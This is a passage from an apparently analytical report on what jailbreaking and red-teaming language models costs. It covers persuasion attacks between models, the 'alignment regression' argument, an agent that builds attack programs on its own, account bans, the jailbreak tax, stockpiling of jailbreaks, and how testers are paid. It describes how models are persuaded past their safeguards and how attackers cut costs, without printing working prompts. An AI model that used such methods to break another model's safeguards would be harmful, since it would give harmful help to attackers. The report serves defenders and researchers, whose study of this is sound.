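Suppose each attacker message has 500 tokens (jargon-heavy ones averaged 532) plus 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, each target reply has 700 tokens, and the attacker's instructions have 1,000. Both models process the whole conversation again at every turn, so ten turns use about 123,000 input tokens and 22,000 output tokens. At assumed prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a tenth of Claude Fable 5's launch prices, one conversation costs about 23 cents. All 2,520 conversations cost about $590, and three judges at the same prices add about $130.

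By this estimate, the entire experiment cost roughly $700, or $7,000 at Fable 5's prices. Wages for the researchers who wrote and tested the instructions probably came to more than $700.

The same numbers give a cost per success for each target. Trying one request on one target took four conversations, one with each attacker, and cost about 93 cents. Dividing that by the target's success rate gives about $1 for each request that DeepSeek-V3 fully answered, $1.50 for GPT-4o and $33 for Claude 4 Sonnet. The confidence interval for Claude 4 Sonnet gives a range of about $10 to $117. The 31-fold gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 4 Sonnet doesn't depend on the assumed token prices if conversations with different targets cost about the same.

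These are prices for one answer to one request, so they aren't comparable with FAR.AI's prices for universal jailbreaks. They also exclude the cost of replacing banned accounts. An attacker who loses an account every few conversations would pay much more than 23 cents per conversation.

### The effect of persuasion alone

An attacker model changes several things at once, including the wording of the request, the number of attempts and the length of the conversation. A team at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School isolated the effect of persuasion by writing its prompts in matched pairs, without using an AI model to do the persuading. One prompt in each pair used a principle of persuasion, such as deference to authority, and the other left the principle out but was similar in length, tone and context.

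Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven principles of persuasion on three small reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The prompts asked for help making one of six regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, for a total of 126,000. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

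Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant, but their size varied. Prompts that first got the model to agree to something milder raised compliance from 47% to 83%, whereas praise raised it only from 19% to 26%. The wording of each prompt also mattered a lot, so Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles.

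The average effect is modest. An attacker needs 2.8 attempts per success at 35.3% compliance and 1.9 at 51.3%, or about a third fewer. The effect could be larger or smaller on other requests, because the researchers deliberately chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with, which leaves the most room for persuasion to work. The study doesn't show how much persuasion would increase compliance in a model that refuses 99% of the time, which is the case developers care about most.

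In the team's earlier study of GPT-4o mini, an older model that doesn't reason, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. The smaller increase in the new study suggests that models have become harder to persuade, although the earlier study also used an easier request, which was to insult the user. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, that the weakness is unlikely ever to disappear completely.

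### The gap between attacker and target

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens as attackers and targets both improve, which matched prompts can't show. It covered more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, drawn from 22 open models used as attackers, after their tendency to refuse was removed, and 29 models used as targets. In each pairing, the attacker tried four published attack methods, including PAIR and TAP, described earlier, on 50 harmful requests. A request counted as broken if any of up to 25 attempts succeeded.

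They measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Stronger attackers succeeded more often, in an almost straight line. Success also fell steeply once the target's score passed the attacker's. Panfilov and colleagues describe the relationship for a typical target with a formula:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The gap is logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The logit stretches out the ends of the scale, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. Putting that score and a higher one into the formula gives these predictions:

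| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 68% |
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 62% | 80% | 9% |

If attacking each request costs the same, a success against the stronger target costs about 3.5 times as much as one against an equally capable target. Upgrading the attacker as well brings the predicted success rate back to 31%. Under this model, successful attacks get cheaper only when attackers improve faster than targets.

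Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attack much better than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that this came from heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse some innocent requests. Later Llama models resisted about as well as their scores predicted. Exam scores are therefore a usable estimate of a target's defences only when developers put roughly similar effort into safety training.

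The formula also predicts that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. It crudely treats a person as an attacker with a fixed exam score of 89.8%. The researchers acknowledge that people reuse each new exploit on other requests, and an exam score captures little of the methods AISI's experts have built up over years to break models.

### The "alignment regression" argument

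Hagendorff and colleagues conclude from their experiment that progress in AI could leave the whole population of models less safe, an effect they call alignment regression. A new model's better reasoning can help someone break the safeguards of older, less capable models, so safety may not improve with each generation as developers might expect.

As an argument about cost, it has two premises and a conclusion:

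1. Stronger models are better at persuading other models.
2. The models that people actually use lag behind the strongest attackers.
3. Attacks on models in use therefore get cheaper over time.

The original experiment can't establish a trend because it compared models from roughly the same period. Its results also only partly fit the premises, because the large Qwen3 235B failed as an attacker and Claude 4 Sonnet mostly resisted persuasion as a target. Studies of newer models from 2026 provide better tests.

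### Whether stronger models persuade better

In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 try to persuade each other, and copies of themselves, to write essays against the scientific or historical consensus. Each of the nine pairings had ten five-turn conversations on each of six topics, ranging from a flat earth to Holocaust denial, for a total of 540. As persuader, Opus got an essay in 41% of its conversations, Qwen in 34% and Grok in 12%. Opus succeeded against a copy of itself 65% of the time.

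The attackers received only a short outline of the conversation and one fallback tactic. Opus came up with further arguments that were not in its instructions. The attackers in the 2025 experiment showed little such initiative, so newer models may need less human preparation. This supports the first premise, though misleading essays are a much milder harm than instructions for a weapon, and the judge also counted essays that carried a disclaimer.

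The attacker's size made surprisingly little difference. Against the same Qwen3.5-397B target, Qwen3.5 attackers with 4 billion, 35 billion and 397 billion parameters succeeded 27%, 27% and 28% of the time. An older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 10% of the time, and Opus 40%. Sixty conversations per attacker could be too few to reveal a modest advantage for larger models, but if size were what mattered, a hundredfold increase should have produced a larger one.

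Research on persuading people has found something similar. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) found that the leading models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Much of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. The study covered single messages, not conversations, but its explanation fits Qwen3 235B, which failed largely because it didn't stick to the task.

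Some models also refuse to play the attacker. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. In *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, Claude Sonnet's refusal rate as the attacker rose from 8% at the second turn to 54% at the fourth. Of the several model families tested in *ATTCK-R* (2026), only Alibaba's Qwen-3 models consistently cooperated.

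These refusals can make a target look safer than it is. In the essay experiment, Qwen3.5-397B's opening messages never included a request for the Holocaust-denial essay, so its low success rate on that topic (1 in 30) is no evidence that the targets' safeguards are strong. Grok 4.20's opening messages always included the request, and the targets still produced no such essay, which is better evidence that they would refuse.

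Refusals are a weak barrier to a determined attacker, though, because anyone can modify a model that has been released for download. Owiredu-Ashley took about ten hours on one data-centre chip to train an attacker that rarely refuses. That would cost $20 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, excluding the cost of running the attacker and assembling the training data. Owners of closed models can refuse or ban people who use those models to write attacks. The relevant attacker for the first premise is therefore the best persuader that will cooperate, which may be well behind the best model in existence.

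### Whether the models in use lag behind

Old models are easy to persuade. When Nogueira and colleagues used the older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the target, every attacker averaged a success rate of at least 78%, including a copy of the target. Replacing Qwen3.5-397B with its 4-billion-parameter version changed success rates by at most 9 percentage points, so a target's generation mattered far more than its size. An organisation that keeps running an old model is exposed to every better attacker that comes out, and to some attackers that are no better than the model it runs.

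Models of similar age differ greatly, however, so age isn't the whole explanation. *MultiTurnPSB* tested GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against the same attacker, GPT-4o-mini. Both gave unsafe answers about a third of the time at the first turn. By the fourth, the rate had risen to 78.8% for GPT-4.1-mini and fallen to 4.1% for Claude. About half of the attacker's second messages simply restated the request, so its persuasion wasn't especially clever. FAR.AI also found a split between models, with cheap universal jailbreaks for two leading models and none for two others.

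A newer version also doesn't always resist persuasion better. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, sent 7,826 harmful requests to three successive Claude models, using one persuasive message per request. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models judged the reply harmful.

| Target | Successes | Success rate | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
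| Claude Opus 4.8 | 235 | 3.00% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 33 | 0.42% | 237 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 597 | 7.63% | 13 |

The number of attempts per success rose sevenfold from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then fell by a factor of 18 at the next release. TAP, which searches through many versions of a request, had success rates that varied much less across the three models, at 8.5%, 5.0% and 8.8% of requests. Part of that variation reflects how often each model answered, since an empty reply can't count as harmful. Among answered prompts, the rates were 10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%. Counting only answered prompts barely changed the results for persuasion.

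Franco changed the attacker between rounds, using a Qwen3 model against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and a newer Qwen3.8 model against Fable 5.1. Some of the increase could come from a better persuader, which would fit the alignment regression argument. Franco doubts that this explains all of it, because a better attacker should do better everywhere, but TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done so. Fable 5 ranks safest under every rule for counting a success, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 swap places if one or two judges are enough.

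The second premise is weakest where a developer attacks its own models first. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker model against a group of defender models that were training at the same time. The attacker earned a reward when an attack worked, and a defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so each side had to improve as the other did. OpenAI devoted about as much computing power to this as to some of its largest training runs of that type, and used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6.

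GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier GPT-5 model, and it found more than human red-teamers did in the same scenarios. It mainly writes prompt injections, so the results may not fully apply to persuading a chatbot to give harmful advice. Still, a developer with a specialised attacker can have an advantage over outsiders who have only general-purpose models. The capability-gap formula doesn't cover this case, because special training can make a model a much better attacker without raising its exam score. An outsider who could afford such training would gain the same advantage.

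### Whether attacks get cheaper

Persuasion tends to work early or not at all, which keeps an attacker's spending per request low. Of the 540 essay conversations, 6% had produced an essay after one turn, 22% after two and 26% after three. The last two turns added only about 2 percentage points. Owiredu-Ashley tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. Persuasion succeeded in four, three of them in the first round, but with so small a sample this result is only suggestive.

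Early turns are also the cheapest. With the token counts and prices assumed above, three turns cost about 4.5 cents and five turns about 8.7. At the success rates in the essay experiment, each essay obtained costs about 17 cents if testers stop after three turns and 31 cents if they continue to five. Testers who want to find many easy failures can save money by stopping early, but they would miss failures that appear only late in a conversation.

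More exhaustive attacks can still be expensive. Franco planned to run PAIR against Fable 5.1 with up to 96 prompts for each of the 7,826 requests, or about 750,000 in total, but ran out of credit and abandoned the plan because of the cost. An attacker who wants one particular answer wouldn't need that many prompts. For a tester who wants to cover every kind of harm, automation lowers the cost of each attempt but can easily raise the total cost.

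The alignment regression argument's conclusion therefore holds best for old or lightly defended models, which are already very cheap to attack and will become cheaper to attack as persuaders improve. For the best-defended models, the evidence doesn't show a steady fall in cost. The number of persuasive messages needed per success rose and then fell within a few Claude releases, and it seems to depend at least as much on how each developer trained its models as on the attackers' skill.

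Even if the price stays at $33 per answer, an attacker may get more usable help from a newer, stronger model than from its predecessor, because jailbreaks reduce the quality of its answers less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five models and found a smaller loss of quality in the more capable ones. The loss was nearly twice as large on hard science questions that need extensive reasoning as on a test of hazardous biology knowledge.

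## Fixed costs, repeat costs and the scale of attacks

Hagendorff and colleagues wrote instructions for their attacker models once, then used them in 2,520 conversations. Most attacks have costs of both kinds. The fixed cost is what it takes to develop an attack, and the repeat cost is what each further use of it takes. With a fixed cost F, a repeat cost m and n uses,

average cost per use = F/n + m.

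Someone who wants a single answer pays the whole fixed cost F for it, but over thousands of answers the cost of each falls to little more than the repeat cost m. A "use" can mean another harmful answer, another model or another victim, so two prices are comparable only if they are for the same kind of use.

The formula also shows when a universal jailbreak is worth developing. Suppose one costs $300 to find and then 5 cents per answer, while persuading the model anew each time costs $1.50 per answer and needs no preparation. The universal jailbreak becomes cheaper at about 207 answers. If better training raised the cost of persuasion to $33 per answer without changing the other costs, the universal jailbreak would become cheaper at ten answers.

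### An attack developed by a coding agent

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) reports both fixed and repeat costs for attacks that an AI agent developed by itself. In each round, the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, edited a program that writes attacks, ran it against the target models for about five minutes, and read the verdicts of three judge models. It kept the edit if the score improved. One run of 36 rounds used four moderately defended targets, and a second run of 150 rounds used two better-defended ones, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The researchers kept the best 200 prompts from each run for reuse.

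The two runs cost $41.07 and $74.78, or $115.85 together, and took about 15.4 hours. Testing the results on another model costs $1 to $3.

| Further models attacked | Share of fixed cost per model | Average cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $115.85 | $117 to $119 |
| 10 | $11.59 | $13 to $15 |
| 100 | $1.16 | $2 to $4 |

The table doesn't account for differences in how well the prompts worked on each model. Prompts from the first run succeeded 88% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini and 3% on GPT-5.2. For the same $1 to $3, an attacker would get about 176 harmful answers from GPT-4.1-mini and 6 from GPT-5.2. An attacker can spread the fixed cost only over models on which the attack works.

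Stronger defences also raised the fixed cost. The agent spent about $16 to get enough successes for the first set of 200 prompts, and about $68 for the second. Prompts that had worked on GPT-5.4 worked only about 29% of the time when the researchers sent them again, so an attacker reusing one would need to send it three or four times, on average, to get another success.

Judging accounted for 54% of the spending in the first run and 72% in the second, because three models read every exchange in full. An attacker could use only one judge. If the three cost about the same, that would cut the total from $116 to about $65, but the agent would have a noisier signal to learn from.

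### What a quoted price leaves out

The $115.85 covers the models that wrote the attacks, answered them and judged them. Gautam and colleagues estimated token counts from the length of the text, and used GPT-4o's prices for two models that had no public price. They don't list their own wages or the cost of the coding agent, which read the results and revised the program over 186 rounds. If each round used $2 worth of tokens (an assumption), the agent would add $372, bringing the fixed cost to about $490. That would roughly quadruple the cost for an attacker with one target, but with a hundred targets the agent would add less than $4 per target.

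UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that cost about $330 to run against one strong commercial filter and about $210 against another. The institute had spent months developing the attack and ran it on accounts exempt from bans. Development time can easily be the largest part of a fixed cost. At the $200 an hour assumed earlier, three months of one expert's work costs about $104,000.

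Attackers who copy a published method avoid that cost. But publication also alerts the developer, who may fix the weakness before these attackers have used it much. So they have a low F, but possibly a low n as well.

### Detection as a cost

An account ban adds to the repeat cost even if the filters let through exactly as much as before. The added cost per success is

flagged queries per success × accounts lost per flagged query × cost of replacing an account.

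Suppose an attack takes 200 queries per success, each query costs 2 cents in tokens, and the provider's systems flag every query. The tokens then cost $4 per success. The table adds the cost of lost accounts, assuming an account costs $20 if it requires only a phone number and a payment card, and $200 if it requires proof of identity.

| Accounts lost per 1,000 flagged queries | Accounts lost per success | Total cost at $20 per account | Total cost at $200 per account |
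|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $4 | $4 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | $10 | $64 |
| 20 | 4 | $84 | $804 |
| 100 | 20 | $404 | $4,004 |

Better monitoring moves the attacker to a lower row of the table, and identity checks move them to a column further right. Query limits slow the attacker down instead. If each account can send 50 queries a day, the attack takes four days with one account or one day with four.

Real loss rates are hard to find. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three AI laboratories of copying Claude's abilities through over 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, or 1.5 accounts per thousand exchanges, the rate used in the second row. It's only a loose guide, because those users were copying a model rather than jailbreaking it, and Anthropic counted the accounts they used, not the ones they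 lost.

Bans also raise the fixed cost, because searching for a new attack produces many failures. Early in the second AutoRISE run, a content filter blocked about 35% of the prompts. If that share had held for all 5,097 samples, the run would have triggered the filter about 1,800 times. At 20 accounts lost per thousand flagged queries and $20 per account, replacing accounts would have cost over $700, on top of $75 for the models.

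Testers usually work on accounts that the developer won't ban, so the prices they report leave out the cost of losing accounts to bans. A developer could estimate that cost by checking how many of the testers' accounts its monitoring would have closed.

Detection has limits as a defence. Identity checks burden honest customers, and monitoring will sometimes get the wrong people banned. An attacker with stolen accounts may pay far less than $20 for each. Bans also can't stop someone who has downloaded a model and runs it on their own computer.

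### Scalable and targeted attacks

Security researchers used a similar split between costs long before chatbots. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) asked why so few internet users seemed to be harmed when so many neglected basic precautions. In answer, he distinguished two kinds of attack. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many people it reaches, so m is close to zero. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so m is large.

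Phishing is the standard example of a scalable attack. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on Herley's work, sending 10 million emails costs hardly more than sending 5 million once the equipment is in place. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they need victims who are worth much more than average, and they need to be able to identify them. Most people aren't worth the effort, so they never experience most attacks.

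*Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a 2011 Microsoft technical report, gives the example that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Automated persuasion lowers the cost of this kind of effort. Suppose an attacker wants to talk online shops' chatbots into issuing vouchers, and each conversation has a 5% chance of working. The attempt is profitable if the voucher is worth more than the cost of a conversation divided by 0.05. For a person who spends half an hour on each conversation, at $200 an hour, the voucher must be worth over $2,000. With an attacker model at 23 cents per conversation, the earlier estimate for Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment, it must be worth over $4.60, so far more shops are worth attacking.

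Persuasion therefore becomes more scalable, but not fully, because each shop needs its own conversation, and a million conversations would still cost $230,000. The attacker also risks losing an account with each conversation. If bans added an average of $1 per conversation, the voucher would have to be worth $24.60, and many of the smaller shops would be safe again.

### Which attacks start to pay

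Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply this reasoning to cybercrime. They model the value of an attack to a criminal who wants money as

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding and exploiting the flaw.

Criminals have traditionally had to choose between attacking many people and tailoring attacks to a few. Software with 10,000 users is easier to break into than software with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so criminals concentrate on popular products. They then treat every victim the same way, usually by locking the files and demanding a ransom, because working out what each person would pay most to protect takes too long. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could make it affordable to attack obscure software and tailor the attack to each victim.

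Their experiments put prices on both. In the first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked for flaws in 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported 54 vulnerable extensions, and the researchers confirmed 19 of them by hand. Three of the flaws were severe. The model's work cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw. Carlini and colleagues judged that this wasn't yet profitable, since companies with millions of users offered an average bounty of only $501 for flaws of a similar type.

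In the second experiment, the researchers searched half a million old company emails for passwords. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 and found about 300, nearly a third of them false alarms. A language model cost roughly $60 to $100 and found over 600, with fewer than 5% false alarms. The researchers estimated that the model was the better buy if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

Mistakes don't matter much to this kind of attacker. If a tenth of the attempts fail because the model imagined a flaw, the attacker loses about a tenth of the income. (Failures that get an account banned cost more, which is another reason for defenders to make them expensive.)

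The AI capabilities described in the paper are out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't build working attacks to confirm the flaws it reported, but newer models such as OpenAI's Astra can. That removes much of the human labour that the $270 left out. The formula still seems sound for criminals who want money, but it is a poor guide to attackers who want one weapon or one particular secret. For them n is 1, so a low repeat cost and a large number of victims make little difference.

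### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

The benefit of an attack also depends on the quality of the answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this with harmless questions that have known answers. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, used eight types of jailbreak to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. Their measure is

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy.

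A model that normally gets 90% of questions right but only 45% when jailbroken has a tax of 50%. Refusals don't count towards the jailbroken accuracy, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers an attacker gets.

The tax varied widely between attacks. The rewriting attacks PAIR and TAP could produce almost useless answers, with a loss of up to 92% in mathematics, while other attacks caused almost no loss. An attack's success rate did not predict its tax, and the larger versions of Llama 3.1 did no better than the smaller ones. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused because of its own safety training, the loss reached 26%.

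A year later, Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that stronger models did lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at maximum length. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 beat an unattacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests.

Dividing the cost per answer by the share of accuracy that survives gives a rough cost per correct answer:

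| Loss of accuracy | Effect on cost per correct answer |
|---|---|
| 7.7% | 1.08 times as much |
| 26% | 1.35 times as much |
| 33.1% | 1.5 times as much |
| 92% | 12.5 times as much |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Anthropic team tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a persistent attacker might. Its jailbreaks were also fixed templates, mostly from experienced red-teamers, and needed no attacker model. The largest losses in the earlier study came from attacks in which a model rewrites the request and can garble it. The low figure for Opus 4.6 may therefore not hold for automated persuasion, and nobody seems to have measured the tax for persuasive conversations with the newest models.

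The 2026 study's results also warrant caution because it covered only Claude models and used multiple-choice science questions as a stand-in for dangerous work. In a preliminary test on a longer task that the model carried out as an agent, the average loss was 40%. Even so, the study's advice that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to spoil the answers seems right, since an attacker can choose the jailbreak that degrades them least.

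Attackers also differ in how well they can spot a wrong answer. Someone who asks for code can run it and try again if it fails. A novice who asks for help with chemistry may have no safe way to check the answers, so even a modest error rate could make them much less useful.

### Whether attackers save their best methods

A jailbreak may be worth more against next year's model than against this year's. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models the choice between using one now and keeping it. The chance that a jailbreak still works halves every h months, as developers improve their safeguards or someone else reports it. Meanwhile, a working jailbreak gains as much value as it has today every time model capability doubles, which takes τ months. Relative to using it today, the expected value of waiting t months is

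(1/2)^(t/h) × (1 + t/τ).

The best time to wait is t = 1.44h − τ, where h is the jailbreak's half-life, or zero if that is negative. The essay sets τ at 4.3 months, based on the evaluation organisation METR's estimate of how fast the length of tasks that models can complete is growing. Waiting then raises the expected value only if the half-life is longer than about three months. With a half-life of six months, the best wait is 4.4 months. The jailbreak then has a 60% chance of still working and is worth twice as much if it does, so the expected gain is 22%. With a half-life of a year, the best wait is 13 months and the expected gain is 90%.

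These results rest on assumptions, not on any evidence that attackers are holding jailbreaks back, though the essay's author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are. The model assumes that the attacker must choose one moment to use the jailbreak. Someone who can use it quietly now and still use it later has little reason to wait, and a fraudster who needs an income can't wait a year. The half-life is also unknown. The essay cites a median survival of about five years for secret software flaws, but jailbreaks probably last much less long because developers retrain and replace their models so often.

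If some attackers wait, the attacks that developers see now are weaker than the ones they will face later, and a year with few attacks is poor evidence that the safeguards are strong. Faster fixes would shorten the life of each jailbreak and, once the half-life falls below three months, remove the incentive to save it for a more dangerous model.

### Falling prices

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches the score, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from 30 cents per question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

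At the average rate of decline, the $270 search of browser extensions from May 2025 would have cost about $9 by September 2026, or $3 per severe flaw. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for work like this, but even if the estimate is ten times too low, the search would still be much closer to breaking even than it was in May 2025.

Attacks on the newest models won't get cheaper at the same rate, because the attacker has to pay whatever the developer charges for the target. In the AutoRISE runs, querying the targets cost about $36 of the $116 total. If everything else became 13 times cheaper and new targets cost as much to query as the old ones, the total would fall to $42, less than a threefold drop. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found something similar for benchmarks. The price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but the cost of running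 the tests stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and reason for longer.

Cheaper models also help testers, sometimes more than they help attackers. One attack in the detection table costs $84 per success, with $4 going to tokens and $80 to lost accounts. If token prices fall by a factor of 13, the attacker still pays over $80. A tester whose accounts are exempt from bans pays 31 cents instead of $4, and can make 13 times as many attempts on the same budget. Attackers get the full benefit too when they use models that anyone can download, because they have no accounts to lose.

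## How testers are organised and paid

Lower token prices do little to reduce the cost of testing that needs people. A developer can pay testers by the hour, for what they find, or for working through a set list of attacks. The choice affects where testers look and determines who loses money when they find nothing.

Suppose an expert has a 30% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in 100 hours. At the $200 an hour assumed earlier, a developer that pays by the hour spends $20,000 and will probably get no jailbreak. With a $35,000 bounty (a standing offer to pay outsiders for each qualifying flaw), the developer pays only if the expert succeeds, so it spends $10,500 on average. The expert earns an average of $105 an hour, with a 70% chance of earning nothing. The bounty would have to be about $67,000 for the expert to average $200 an hour, and an expert who needs a reliable income might want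 more than that.

| Arrangement | What the developer or sponsor pays for | Who bears the risk of finding nothing | What the pay rewards | What it neglects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | Hours | Developer | Knowledge of the system | Findings that would delay a release |
| Contracted experts | Hours or a report | Developer | Depth in an agreed area | Anything outside that area |
| Paid crowd | Completed tasks | Developer | Volume | Attacks that take long to develop |
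| Public event | Wide participation | Volunteers | Variety of testers | Depth |
| Prize contest | The best results among entrants | Mostly entrants | Speed and number of successes | Slow searches |
| Bug bounty | Qualifying findings | Finders | Whatever the rules count as severe | Everything else |
| Automated service | Attempts or coverage | Developer | Repetition and breadth | Ideas the attacker model lacks |

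Developers often combine these arrangements. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, credits testers who worked through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties, as well as UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and FAR.AI, which ran separate tests.

### Staff, contractors and crowds

Teams of chosen experts, whether staff or contractors, usually get the most time and the best access. Two of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined lasted six or seven months before release, and experts sometimes received versions of a model without its safeguards. Crowd testers had 30 to 50 minutes per task. They mostly tried whatever produced harmful output quickly, so the harder kinds of attack may not have been tested at all.

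Salaried testers are in an awkward position because their employer wants to release the product. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, while an outside team might recommend it but usually can't enforce it. Hiring outsiders to work alongside staff does more to bring in ideas than to give testers the power to block a release. In November 2026 OpenAI announced an arrangement of this kind for its company systems, in which researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's own models to attack its defences.

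In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, HackerOne's chief executive, Sprague (2026), argues that companies relying on the same few models will share the same blind spots. HackerOne makes its money from human researchers, so she has an interest in the conclusion. But DeepMind's 2022 attacker model did have this problem, using the same word in 78% of its questions. The drawback applies even more to fully automated services.

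### The DEF CON event of 2023

Over two and a half days in August 2023, 2,244 people at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas tested models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* names three organisers: SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence. Their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 challenges, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions for grading. Graders accepted 2,702 submissions, or 42%. (The slides give 45%, perhaps because some submissions went ungraded.)

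The prizes were three graphics cards worth $4,500 each, or $5 per accepted submission. That figure leaves out nearly all of the cost. Scale AI supplied the testing platform, SeedAI flew in 220 students, and the participants were unpaid. If each participant spent 50 minutes, they worked about 1,870 hours in total. Paying them $20 an hour would have added about $37,000, or $14 per accepted submission.

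The money paid for broad but uneven testing. Participants held 2,350 conversations about extracting a hidden credit card number but only 275 about false information on citizens' rights. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that graders accepted 76% of submissions showing faulty maths and 61% of those showing false geography, but that getting a chatbot to break its own rules was rather hard. Many of the accepted submissions were therefore maths errors.

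The results also could not be used to rank the models. A summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) explains that the data carried no vendor labels, and that some developers had entered research models with little safety training while others entered systems with extra layers of protection. The organisers mainly wanted to give people outside the AI companies a say in testing, and the numbers mattered less for that purpose.

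Later public events have been more specialised. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the following year's DEF CON event as "less flashy and more procedural", with a realistic evaluation instead of one-off tricks. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) had just over 80 people from 14 Asian countries look for data leaks in AI applications. Its first edition tested for stereotypes in regional languages, which a developer's own staff may not speak.

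### Prize contests

Contests pay for results from a fixed prize pool, so the sponsor knows the bill in advance. Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, Gray Swan and UK AISI ran the largest contest of its time, targeting AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a shopping site. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The prize pool was $171,800.

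What a success cost depends on how many of the successes were worth having:

| Unit | Number | Prize money per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 1,800,000 | $0.10 |
| Success | 62,000 | $2.77 |
| Attack kept for a later benchmark | 4,700 | $37 |
| Pairing of model and scenario | 968 | $177 |

The contest produced an average of 64 successes per pairing. For the benchmark, the organisers applied a stricter judge and kept at most five attacks per pairing. Many of the rest were probably near-copies, since one reusable template worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Near-copies have some value as training examples, but $2.77 per success is misleadingly low for a sponsor looking for new weaknesses. That figure also excludes computing. If each attempt cost 2.2 cents, the price worked out earlier for one short exchange with Claude Fable 5, running the models would have added about $40,000.

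The prizes rewarded the number of breaks, speed, and being first to break a target. In results published by Gray Swan, three of the top five participants tied at 924 breaks. That equals 44 scenarios times 21 models, so they had probably broken nearly every model in every scenario. Their winnings still ranged from $3,659 to $9,262, presumably because of the prizes for speed and first breaks. Nine of the top ten together won about $46,000, over a quarter of the pool, and everyone else averaged roughly $60.

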